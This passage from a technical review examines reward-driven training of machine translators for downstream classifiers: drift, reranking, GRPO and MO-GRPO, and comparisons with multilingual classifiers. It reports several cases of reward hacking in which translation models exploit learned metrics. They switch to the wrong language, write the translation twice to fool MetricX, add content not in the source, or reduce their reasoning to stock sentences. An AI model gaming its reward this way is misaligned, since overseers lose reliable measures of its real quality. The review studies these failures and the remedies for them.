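Stopping early helps only if the measure used to choose the stopping point reflects drift. Lee and colleagues used the German score, and Buck and colleagues used the reward on validation questions. Both criteria can favour a version whose language has drifted badly. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, argue that researchers should instead compare methods by how much drift they cause for a given reward. They propose periodically resetting the model during training as an alternative to the KL penalty. Lu and colleagues had found that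 resetting the student all the way to the original model in every round soon stopped the German from improving.

### Choosing among ordinary translations

The safest way to prevent drift is to use reranking instead of retraining the translator. The generic system produces several translations of each text, and a separate program chooses among them.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe a picture so that a listener could tell it from another one. They froze a captioning model, sampled 20 captions from it and trained only the part that picks one. They report that this worked better with human listeners than the other methods they tried, including mixed training and fine-tuning with a KL penalty. The choice of caption can matter a lot even when every option is ordinary English. When the pictures were similar,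 people found the right one 81% of the time from a random human-written caption and 97% of the time from a caption chosen to distinguish the two.

Reranking is related to the KL penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that choosing the best of many samples produces similar outputs to training with a KL constraint, under the simplifying assumptions that the model draws each word independently and the reward adds up word by word. By the bound given earlier, choosing the best of 20 samples moves the output distribution by at most 2.05 nats.

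The question-rewriting experiments show how much of a gain can come from choosing alone. Buck and colleagues sent 20 versions of each question to BiDAF and trained a small network to select the best answer. These are the F1 scores on the test questions:

| Source of the questions | One version | 20 versions and a trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 34.6 | – |
| Subsets of its words | 29.0 | 42.8 |
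| Rewriter before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Rewriter after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

The full system improved on the original questions by 11.0 points. With the rewriter from before reinforcement learning, the gain was 8.3 points, so the strange language accounts for only the remaining 2.7 points.

A sentiment pipeline could do the same with 20 ordinary translations of each tweet, but unlike in training, it can't calculate the reward because the correct label of a new tweet is unknown. Picking the translation with the most confident classification is risky. For the pizza tweet, the classifier might be 95% sure that the "Great" version is positive and only 90% sure that the "Typical!" version is negative, so the pipeline would choose the wrong label. In the question-rewriting experiment, choosing by BiDAF's confidence gave an F1 of 40.2 with the final rewriter,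 compared with 45.6 for the trained selector. But that selector learned from about two million examples, roughly half of which Buck and colleagues discarded as uninformative. A few hundred labelled tweets may not be enough to train one.

Reranking also requires 20 translations and 20 classifications for every text, for as long as the system is in use. It can only choose from translations that the generic system produces. A translation with a probability of 0.001, like the "Typical!" version, would appear among 20 samples only 2% of the time. The slogan, with a probability of 0.000001, would appear among the samples for about one tweet in 50,000.

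## When the safeguard is itself a learned score

Keeping a translator close to the generic system also preserves that system's mistakes. A reward for meaning can correct them, and a quality estimation model can compute that reward without reference translations. A developer with a few hundred labelled tweets could therefore add a COMETKiwi or MetricX score to the classifier's probability and train on the sum.

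A learned score used as a safeguard is another proxy objective. A metric may rank finished translation systems sensibly and still fail as a reward, because training favours the outputs that the metric overrates.

### Sentences that score well against any reference

BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to maximise BLEURT and other metrics, using minimum risk training, which raises the expected score over a set of sampled translations. This exposed universal translations, which score highly against any reference. BARTScore, another learned metric, had the same weakness. Yan and colleagues traced the problem to biases in the metrics' training data and to the way the metrics work. Adding constraints on individual words and word pieces made the metrics more robust.

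A universal translation resembles "I'm happy", but its high score is an error. BLEURT's input includes the reference, so an unrelated sentence should score low, whereas a stock sentence is the best answer to a sentiment reward. Adding a learned metric to a classifier reward therefore helps only as long as training doesn't find a sentence that exploits this kind of error and also sounds cheerful.

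*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways in which a learned reward can overrate bad text. Noise in the human ratings can accidentally link a pattern to high scores. Such a link can also occur naturally in the data. Finally, training can move the generator towards kinds of text that were absent from the reward's training data, a problem known as covariate shift. In the paper's experiments, the learned rewards were accurate on data similar to what they were trained on, but reinforcement learning still amplified the bad patterns.

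### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most recent work on rewards for translation uses large language models and group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each source text, GRPO samples a group of $G$ translations and scores all of them. It then converts each reward $r_k$ into an advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to change a translation's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one update. A KL penalty is usually added to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point.

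With rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would be the same for rewards of 7, 8, 9 and 10, since only the relative differences within the group matter. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the text. Unlike MO-Reinforce, GRPO makes below-average samples less likely, but the best translation in a bad group still gets a positive advantage.

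### The reward with the larger spread dominates

If a developer adds two rewards together under GRPO, the one that varies more within a group has more influence. *MO-GRPO* proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

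The proposed remedy, also called MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately within the group before adding the rewards up. The earlier pizza tweet, whose correct label is negative, shows the difference. Its four translations here have invented scores from a learned quality metric and a sentiment classifier.

| Translation | Quality | Classifier | Sum | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
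| Great, the pizza came cold and without cheese. | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.79 | −1.72 | −0.80 |
| Typical! The pizza came cold and without cheese. | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Cold pizza, no cheese. Awful! | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.63 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| I'm sorry. | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 0.35 | −0.96 |

The standard deviation is 0.09 for the quality scores and 0.39 for the classifier's probabilities. Under GRPO, the advantage correlates at 0.98 with the classifier's probability and at −0.43 with quality, so training makes "I'm sorry" more probable. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.45, and "I'm sorry" becomes less probable.

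A harmonic mean would be less effective with a learned metric than with BLEU, because learned metrics often give bad translations middling scores rather than near-zero ones. With a quality score of 0.52, "I'm sorry" has a harmonic mean of 0.68, not far below the 0.80 for the "Typical!" version.

Standardising the rewards separately can also backfire. Suppose four translations of the holiday tweet have the same quality scores as in the table, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.93, 0.93, 0.95 and, for "I'm happy", 0.99. Plain GRPO gives "I'm happy" an advantage of −1.62, because the classifier's probabilities now vary less than the quality scores. MO-GRPO magnifies the small differences between the probabilities until they count as much as the large differences in quality. This raises the advantage of "I'm happy" to 0.01, so training no longer discourages it. Most tweets get the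 correct label after an ordinary translation, so this case would be common.

Dividing by a fixed number avoids the problem. With the pizza tweet's 0.39 as the divisor for the classifier's probabilities, "I'm happy" would have an advantage of −1.53. *MO-GRPO* tested a version with a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, measured in advance on older data. This version also prevented gaming, though its scores were slightly lower. However, these statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning unstable.

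### When readable Chinese turned into English

*MO-GRPO* rewarded language models for BLEURT and readability in its translation experiments. The readability score, like a sentiment classifier's, is computed from the output without the source text, so these experiments are the closest parallel among the recent studies to optimising translations for a classifier.

For English–Chinese, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4o-mini compared its translations with the starting model's. The researchers also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

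| Training | BLEURT | Preferred to the starting model | Output not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 0.62 | 33.2% | 68.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.60 | 28.3% | 70.7% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 71.7% | 5.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for the wrong language | 0.70 | 71.5% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO, penalty for the wrong language | 0.71 | 74.0% | 0.6% |

After GRPO training, more than two thirds of the outputs were not in Chinese, because text in another language got a better readability score. The same happened with Japanese. When asked for easily readable Japanese, the Llama model wrote a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability, while a translation in Japanese scored 0.40.

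BLEURT did little to prevent this. The English sentence scored 0.57 and the Japanese one 0.69. In the Chinese experiment, BLEURT fell by only 0.07 while the share of outputs in the wrong language rose by 54 percentage points. Gains in the classifier reward can easily outweigh such a small penalty for a complete failure.

A large penalty for output in the wrong language removed most of the problem even without MO-GRPO. Once a developer knows how a reward can be gamed, fixing it may work about as well as rebalancing it. But MO-GRPO reduced wrong-language outputs without anyone having to anticipate them.

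Larger groups made the gaming worse under GRPO. With the Japanese model Sarashina, increasing the group from two samples per text to six raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64. Under MO-GRPO, both scores changed by only 0.01. All these results rely on automatic judges, and the BLEURT reward requires reference translations.

### What quality estimation overlooks

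Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, aimed to improve translation into languages with few human translations. They trained translation models using only source texts from news sites, with no reference translations, and took the reward from MetricX.

In one example, a model had to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation lost only 2.36 of MetricX's 25 points, an English paraphrase lost 3.08, and a Chinese version that added a clause about athletes not having to worry lost 2.05.

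A model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference. When there is a reference, it follows the translation in the input, so MetricX apparently treated the second copy as a matching reference. Larger models didn't do this.

Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. The language check uses a program that identifies languages, and gives any output in the wrong language the worst possible reward, −25. The word-alignment check looks for missing or added content. A multilingual model represents each word as a vector, and the check pairs source and target words whose vectors are similar in context. If $a$ pairs link a source text of $m$ words with a translation of $n$ words, the alignment score is

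$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Additions increase $n$ without adding pairs, while omissions reduce $a$. If the translation is in the right language, the reward is the MetricX score plus 20 times the alignment score. Including the alignment score made it possible to game the reward by copying words from the source, since they align perfectly with themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore used another program to find and remove copied fragments before computing the alignment.

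They tested the full method, called WALAR, on LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters, in 1,414 language directions. The table reports spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works with word pieces, and xCOMET, a learned metric. Any output in the wrong language gets the minimum xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in word pieces | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
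| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, language and alignment (WALAR) | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

With MetricX alone, the translator almost completely stopped using the requested language. The language check fixed that, but spBLEU remained more than four points below the starting model because the translations contained too much text. The alignment check brought their length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value.

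The xCOMET scores are slightly higher without the alignment check, so a developer who chose between the two versions by xCOMET would have kept the one that over-translates. On the development texts, raising the weight on alignment from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but lowered xCOMET from 73.58 to 72.53. At 25, both scores were lower than at 20. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight, partly because training on one learned metric can inflate others.

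Human raters preferred the WALAR translation in 42% of cases for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and rated it equal in 34%. For English–Kannada, the shares were 51% and 39%. The improvement is therefore not just an artefact of automatic metrics, at least for these two pairs.

Liu and colleagues also used the same reward more cautiously. They sampled 32 translations of each text, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to imitate it. This raised spBLEU to 18.8, an increase about two thirds as large as the one from reinforcement learning.

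### A higher score for meaning and a lower BLEU

The gymnastics example shows what a learned score can miss in a single sentence. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, observed the effect during training. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to write out its reasoning and then translate. The texts came from ten domains, including law, medicine and subtitles, and all had reference translations.

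When Ye and colleagues rewarded translation quality using only a learned score for meaning, that score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They found that the model was producing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. Adding BLEU to COMET in the reward made both scores rise. This remedy needs reference translations, so developers who turned to learned scores because they had no references can't use it.

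The reward depended on the translation and a required format, but not on the content of the reasoning. When training started directly from the base model, the reasoning also collapsed, soon shrinking to a few stock sentences with or without a KL penalty. For Chinese–English, three of these sentences made up about 73% of all reasoning texts. One was a statement that the model would translate the sentence into English.

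The translations didn't collapse in this way, because their reward depended on the content of each source text. This contrast within one model and one training run supports the earlier explanation for the collapsed tweet translations, that text tends to become generic when its specific content doesn't affect the reward. Ye and colleagues kept the reasoning from collapsing by first training the model on about 7,000 worked examples.

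### Retraining the scorer against the translator

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model specifically to judge English translations of Chinese video subtitles. It learned to score GPT-4o's translations above those of the smaller model they wanted to improve, and it did so 99.5% of the time.

Despite that accuracy, the translator gamed the reward model. The reward kept rising during GRPO training, but according to GPT-4o's ratings, the translator at first came closer to the strong translations and later fell further behind them. It had begun to add content that wasn't in the source. Li and colleagues attributed this to covariate shift, since the reward model had seen weak translations only from the original translator and the new ones had different faults.

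Their method, RIVAL, therefore updates the reward model as well. Each round has two steps:

1. The current translator translates a set of texts, and the reward model learns to prefer strong translations to these new ones. The training data also includes some of the translator's earlier outputs.
2. With the reward model fixed, GRPO trains the translator on its scores.

Three rounds on the subtitles gave average GPT-4o ratings of 3.26, 3.68 and 3.53, compared with 3.13 for the starting model. Training the translator to imitate the strong translations gave 3.46. Retraining the scorer therefore helped, but the third round made the translations worse. COMETKiwi didn't detect this, since it rose in every round, from 65.22 to 66.27 and 66.49. (GPT-4o was judging translations trained to resemble its own, so its ratings may be too generous.)

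Li and colleagues then gave the reward model a second task, predicting a translation's BLEU score. They tested both versions on news texts. These are the results for English–Chinese:

| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Imitating references | 38.77 | 71.39 |
| Preference reward, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| Preference reward, round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 |
| Preference reward, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 |
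| With predicted BLEU, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| With predicted BLEU, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| With predicted BLEU, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Without predicted BLEU, actual BLEU fell by 1.6 points in each further round while COMETKiwi rose. Ye and colleagues treated the same pattern as reward hacking, but Li and colleagues suggested that the model was finding good translations with different wording. Either explanation is possible, because harmless synonyms also lower BLEU. The subtitle ratings give some reason to suspect reward hacking, since they fell in the third round while COMETKiwi rose. Human ratings of the news translations would have helped settle the question.

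Once the reward model has learned to predict BLEU, the translator can be trained without reference translations, though training the reward model still requires them. The reward model had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the translator, and had to be retrained in every round.

### Scoring the candidates side by side

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of translations, so a scorer that can't distinguish between good candidates provides little guidance. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that language models often gave several translations the same top score when they judged each one separately. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero, while a wrong ranking trains the translator to prefer worse translations.

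Yang and colleagues instead put the source and all the candidates into one prompt. The judge writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and gives each a score. A mistranslated idiom may look plausible by itself but stand out beside a correct version.

They measured the share of translation pairs that a judge put in the right order. A tie counted as correct only if the two translations were equally good. The last column of the table covers difficult Chinese and English texts with idioms, slang and specialist terms. For these, the judge had to prefer an expert's translation to the one with the highest BLEURT score among four machine translations.

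| Judge | Candidates scored | Average | Difficult texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | separately | 56.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | together | 70.1% | 88.9% |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | separately | 60.2% | 46.7% |
| Reward model trained on preferences | separately | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| GRRM | together | 64.4% | 73.9% |

Yang and colleagues trained GRRM, a judge with seven billion parameters, because using a model as large as Gemini throughout training would be too slow and expensive. They trained it on about 18,800 examples annotated by Gemini. GRRM did much better than COMETKiwi on the difficult texts, but only slightly better than the preference-trained model on average. Some of the gap between separate and joint scoring comes from ties, which make a comparison useless for training but don't reward the worse translation.

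With GRRM as the reward, GRPO raised BLEURT by 7.5 points and a language model's ratings by 16 points, averaged over seven languages, compared with the same translator before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues also report that reward models that score candidates separately were prone to gaming.

Joint scores have no fixed scale. A translation with the top score is only the best of its group, so the average score can't show whether the translator is improving or collapsing. If every candidate is a stock sentence, GRPO will reinforce the least bad one.

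### What each remedy needs and misses

These remedies address different problems, and a developer can combine several of them. The last column is partly inferred from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising each reward separately | several samples per text | one reward dominating because it varies more | errors that all the rewards miss; tiny differences that standardising magnifies |
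| Language check | a language identifier | output in the wrong language | any text in the right language, including "I'm happy" |
| Word alignment | a multilingual model that represents words as vectors | omissions and additions | a wrong word with a similar vector, such as "warm" for "cold" |
| BLEU alongside a learned score | references for the training texts | vague paraphrases and copied source words | a single wrong word that reverses the sentiment |
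| Retraining the scorer | a stronger translator and repeated training | gaming of an outdated scorer | new errors that appear before the next update |
| Scoring candidates together | a language model that can compare them | ties, and errors that stand out by comparison | faults that all the candidates share |

The language check takes the least computation and has the clearest evidence. It reduced wrong-language output from 92% to 4% in one study and from 69% to about 1% in another, but it addresses only that fault. Word alignment does more to protect content and needs no reference translations, but it may penalise good free translations, because an idiom often has no word-for-word counterpart.

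### What carries over to a classifier reward

All five recent systems translate for human readers, and none includes a downstream classifier in its reward. Some of their findings still apply when the reward does include one. The effect of variance, for example, follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any rewards that GRPO adds together. A developer can check for it before training by sampling a group of translations for each of a few hundred tweets and comparing how much the classifier's probability and the quality score vary within each group.

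The alignment check should also transfer, because it depends only on the source and the translation. The invented holiday tweet has 11 German words and its faithful translation has 13 English ones. If 11 pairs link them, the alignment score is 22/24, or 0.92. "I'm happy" has two words, and even if one of them matched a word in the tweet, the score would be 2/13, or 0.15. With WALAR's weight of 20, the faithful translation would lead by about 15 points. The classifier's probability can differ by at most 1, so the developer would have to choose a much smaller weight for the classifier to have any influence.

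The failure rates are only analogies. The translators in the 2019 tweet experiment had learned to produce only English, so they had little opportunity to switch languages. A multilingual language model can switch to Korean or English when the reward allows it, so a developer who uses one for the same task should expect the problem and include a language check.

A learned quality score in a sentiment pipeline is also likely to suffer from covariate shift, because it is trained on ratings of ordinary translations. Retraining the quality scorer on the translator's latest outputs, as RIVAL does, could help. Retraining the sentiment classifier would not help, because a translation such as "I'm happy" really is positive, even if it leaves out content from the source. The new training data would give it the same label the classifier already predicts.

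Adding a classifier reward may also put more pressure on the quality score than in these studies. When MetricX was the only reward, the translator exploited errors in MetricX, but it had no other reward for leaving things out. A classifier reward often favours omissions, and training would then push the translator towards text that the classifier labels with confidence and the quality score overrates. The readability experiments show that this can happen with two rewards, but nobody seems to have measured it with a sentiment classifier and quality estimation.

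If COMETKiwi is part of the reward, the developer needs a different measure to decide when to stop. Another learned metric is a poor substitute, as the xCOMET scores for over-translated text show. A more independent check would be BLEU on a few hundred tweets with reference translations, or human ratings of a sample.

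## Choosing between an optimised translator, an ordinary one and no translation

The safeguards described so far are meant to limit the damage from optimising a translator. A developer can also leave the translator unchanged and adapt the classifier, or classify the source text without translating it. Every option needs some labelled source texts for testing. The table lists what else each one needs.

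| Option | Labelled source texts for training | Human translations | Access to the English classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | none | none beyond those used to train the generic system | its labels |
| Optimised translator | a few hundred | none, unless the reward includes BLEU | its probability for every sampled translation |
| Classifier retrained on translated text | none | none | its training data and permission to retrain it |
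| Multilingual classifier on the source text | none, but a hundred can help a lot | none | only its English training data |
| Language model that labels the source text | none | none | none |

A multilingual classifier is built on a model that has learned from text in many languages, so training it to label English texts also teaches it, to some extent, to label German or Swahili ones. The few hundred labelled texts that MO-Reinforce requires can improve such a classifier too, so a comparison between the two is fair only if both use the same labelled texts.

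### News stories in Italian, German and Spanish

Tebbifakhr, Negri and Turchi (2020), in *Machine-oriented NMT Adaptation for Zero-shot NLP tasks*, made this comparison on the four news topics from their other 2020 study. They trained one translator from Italian, German and Spanish into English, and trained an English BERT classifier on 10,000 labelled stories. The test set again had 4,000 stories per language.

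They built the translator in three versions. One was a standard Transformer. The other two used multilingual BERT, a model pretrained on text in more than 100 languages, either as the whole encoder (the part that reads the source text) or as an input layer below a newly trained encoder. Before any adaptation, the results were as follows:

| System | Italian BLEU | Italian F1 | German BLEU | German F1 | Spanish BLEU | Spanish F1 |
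|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT as the classifier, no translation | – | 70.2 | – | 87.0 | – | 80.6 |
| Standard translator | 25.56 | 76.1 | 21.86 | 88.8 | 32.02 | 84.2 |
| Translator with BERT as input layer | 21.88 | 75.3 | 19.04 | 88.9 | 28.12 | 85.8 |
| Translator with BERT as encoder | 20.19 | 74.5 | 17.18 | 86.1 | 26.15 | 85.9 |

Ordinary translation beat the multilingual classifier in eight of nine comparisons. In Spanish, the translator with the lowest BLEU score gave the best classification, 1.7 points above the standard translator. Tebbifakhr and colleagues concluded that BLEU doesn't correlate highly with the classifier's performance. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured BLEU on texts from the Ubuntu software project and F1 on news, and a translator can be worse at software terms without being worse at news.

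They then adapted each translator with MO-Reinforce, using 100 labelled stories per topic in either Italian or German. They used no Spanish labels, so the Spanish scores show whether the adaptation transfers from a closely related language (Italian) or a distant one (German). They also trained the multilingual classifier further on the same labels.

| System | Dropout while sampling | Italian, after Italian labels | Spanish, after Italian labels | Spanish, after German labels |
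|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT as the classifier | – | 82.9 | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| Standard translator | off | 77.8 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| BERT as input layer | off | 76.8 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| BERT as encoder | off | 76.7 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| Standard translator | on | 82.5 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| BERT as input layer | on | 84.0 | 82.7 | 76.0 |
| BERT as encoder | on | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.8 |

Without dropout, the optimised translators gained only about two points in Italian and scored clearly below the multilingual classifier. With dropout, two of the three scored above the multilingual classifier, the best of them by 1.1 points, or 44 stories. That lead could be due to chance if there were more than about 500 stories that only one of the two systems classified correctly, which is easily possible with such different systems.

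In Spanish, however, all six scores with dropout fell below those of the unadapted translators, by 1.9 to 3.1 points after Italian labels and by 8.5 to 9.8 after German ones. Without dropout, Italian labels raised the standard translator's Spanish score by 1.9 points and German labels raised it by 0.1. Tebbifakhr and colleagues explained that dropout widens exploration, which specialises the translator in the labelled language. A translator that does the classifying itself would also rely on cues from Italian or German stories, and these may not work in Spanish.

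Tebbifakhr and colleagues stressed that even the weakened translators did better in Spanish than the multilingual classifier trained on the same labels. After training on German labels, however, that classifier scored only 73.2, down from 80.6. The best choice for Spanish would have been a translator adapted without dropout, or one not adapted at all. A developer with no labelled Spanish stories could not have known this, because dropout gave better scores in Italian.

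They did not report BLEU after adaptation, so the study can't show how much of the stories' content survived.

### Adapting the classifier to translated text

The English classifiers in the MO-Reinforce experiments were trained on ordinary English but had to label machine translations, which read differently. In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) reduced this mismatch without using a reward to train the translator. They translated each English training text into other languages and back into English, kept its label, and trained the classifier on both the originals and the round-trip versions.

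They also tried adapting the translator. They machine-translated the classifier's English training texts into other languages, then trained the translator to reproduce the English originals from those translations. This makes its output resemble the classifier's training text. It is a form of optimising for a classifier, but the training target is always a complete English text, so training doesn't reward the translator for leaving content out.

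The table shows average accuracy on two of their six tasks. In XNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MARC, it predicts how many stars a customer gave in an Amazon review, which is close to sentiment classification.

| Approach | XNLI | Star ratings (MARC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation, English classifier | 79.9 | 57.6 |
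| Translator adapted to the classifier's training texts | 83.8 | 58.3 |
| Classifier retrained on round-trip translations | 85.2 | 58.8 |
| Both | 85.9 | 59.1 |
| Multilingual classifier, trained on English | 80.1 | 60.6 |
| Multilingual classifier, training texts also translated into the other languages | 84.3 | 60.8 |

Retraining the classifier raised accuracy by 5.3 points on XNLI and by 1.2 points on star ratings. With a stronger English model, the translation approach was best on four of the six tasks, mainly those that require knowledge or common sense. On star ratings, the multilingual classifier did better with the untranslated reviews. Artetxe and colleagues argue that sentiment is a shallow enough task that a stronger English model adds too little to make up for the errors translation introduces.

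They also give a way to estimate how much retraining could help, using only English data. Suppose a classifier scores 90% when its training and test texts are both original English, 84% when only the test texts are round-trip translations, and 88% when both are. The information lost in one translation step is then

$$\frac{90 - 88}{2} = 1 \text{ point}$$

and the loss from the mismatch in style is

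$$\frac{88 - 84}{2} = 2 \text{ points.}$$

Dividing by two assumes that both directions of the round trip do equal damage. In this invented case, retraining the classifier could recover two of the three lost points without changing the translations. A developer should make this calculation before optimising a translator, or they may credit the translator with a gain that retraining could have provided.

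### Labelling the source text with a multilingual classifier

A later system shows most clearly how much a few labels change the comparison. In *T3L*, Jauregi Unanue, Haffari and Piccardi (2023) connected a translator to an English classifier and trained them together on labelled texts in the source language. They avoided reinforcement learning, which they considered noisy and unstable. Instead of text, their translator gives the classifier "soft" words. If it assigns "agents" a probability of 0.6 and "operatives" 0.4, the classifier receives a mixture of the two words' vectors in those proportions. Training can then send the classifier's error signal straight back through the translator.

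They compared it with a multilingual classifier based on the same pretrained model. These are the average accuracies over seven languages on news stories from the same corpus as above:

| Labelled stories in the source language | Multilingual classifier | Translator and classifier trained together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.78 | 75.76 |
| 10 | 67.44 | 78.16 |
| 100 | 81.65 | 82.54 |

With 100 labels, the translation system's lead fell from 9 points to 0.9, and the multilingual classifier was ahead in Japanese, Russian and Chinese. The translation system also took about twelve times as long per story. On a set of legal documents, the multilingual classifier led by an average of 1.17 points with 100 labels.

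Better translation didn't always help either. XNLI accuracy rose steadily with the translator's BLEU score for Greek, but for Spanish it levelled off at about 22 BLEU and later declined slightly. A developer whose translator is already decent may therefore gain little from improving it for the classifier.

Multilingual classifiers do worse when the available training data doesn't match the texts. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared ways to detect toxic posts in 17 languages. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic post a higher score than a random harmless one. Translating into English gave a higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages when the classifiers had not been trained on similar data, but in only three of seven when a classifier had been trained on similar data in the source language.

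The first of these figures may slightly favour translation, because the researchers compared the best result from each approach and translation offered more combinations of systems to choose from. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both approaches used the same classifier. None of the classifiers was trained on translated text, so retraining them on it might have increased translation's advantage.

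### Asking a language model for the label

A language model needs no special training to label a text. The developer describes the labels in a prompt and adds the text, either in the original language or in translation. In the Meta study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was less accurate at labelling posts than a conventional English classifier applied to translations in six of seven languages with little training data. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would do.

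In *How and Where to Translate?*, a 2025 study at Amazon, Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues tested how well five small models of similar size could pick a French or Hindi speaker's intent from a list. With English instructions, accuracy ranged from 18.5% to 45.4%, although the list always included the correct intent. Translating the instructions and candidate intents into the speaker's language lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy in Hindi by a third but raised that of a BLOOMZ model in French by 13.4%, so a developer has to test the language of the instructions separately for each model. The study never translated the speaker's own words, so it doesn't show whether doing so would help.

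Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, used a much larger model, DeepSeek-v3.1, and compared exam questions in the original language with English translations. These are some of the accuracies:

| Language | Original | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
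| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% |

For languages with plenty of training text, translation changed accuracy by about a point or less. It helped a lot with Swahili and Yoruba, even though those translations were worse. The researchers attribute the Korean result to a lack of Korean training data, but a fault in the prompt seems more likely, because in another of their comparisons a different Korean prompt raised accuracy from 36.7% to 77.6%.

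They also trained a small program to choose between the two answers for each question. The program reached 82.3%, compared with 81.7% for always translating, but this method requires running the model on both versions. Other recent work also decides whether to translate each text. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to call a translator and rewards it when the translation is useful. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) adapts the choice to signals from inside the model. *TAPO* (2026) trains a model to translate mathematics problems before solving them and includes a translation metric in the reward.

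All of these systems answer questions, which is a different task from labelling a tweet. In the toxicity study, translation helped more in languages with more training text, the opposite of what Wu, Wei and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, and a mistranslated slur may affect a toxicity label more than clumsy wording affects the answer to an exam question. A developer therefore can't tell from the language alone whether to translate.

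### Does the case for an optimised translator still hold?

In 2019, an optimised translator beat both an ordinary one and a classifier trained on a few hundred source texts. The alternatives have improved since then. A multilingual classifier can use the same labels and came within about a point of the best optimised translator on Italian news. Retraining the English classifier requires no labelled source texts. For common languages, a large language model may lose little by reading the original text. Nobody seems to have compared MO-Reinforce with such a model on the same labelling task, so the optimised translator might still do better, but developers have no evidence that it would.

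The case for an optimised translator is strongest when the developer must use a particular English classifier and can't retrain it. An outside company may run the classifier, for example, or the developer may need labels comparable with those for English texts. The classifier still has to return probabilities. Training with 400 labelled stories, five samples each and 50 passes over the data, as in the news experiment, requires 100,000 classifications. The developer also needs enough labelled texts to test the translator in every language it will be used for.

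### Must a translation be faithful if nobody reads it?

In that situation, the translator's output doesn't need to convey the source, though some people would object to that. Tebbifakhr and colleagues argue that text meant for a program should be judged by its fitness for that purpose, not by adequacy and fluency. A multilingual classifier also turns a tweet into something people can't read, a list of numbers, without drawing the same objection. If "I'm happy" leads to the correct label more often than a faithful translation does, requiring the faithful translation produces more wrong labels and benefits no one, because nobody reads it. Anyone who later wants to know what the tweet said can translate the original again.

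Making translations readable can reduce accuracy. When Jauregi Unanue and colleagues replaced the soft words with ordinary text in their Swahili experiment, XNLI accuracy fell from 62.11% to 57.73%.

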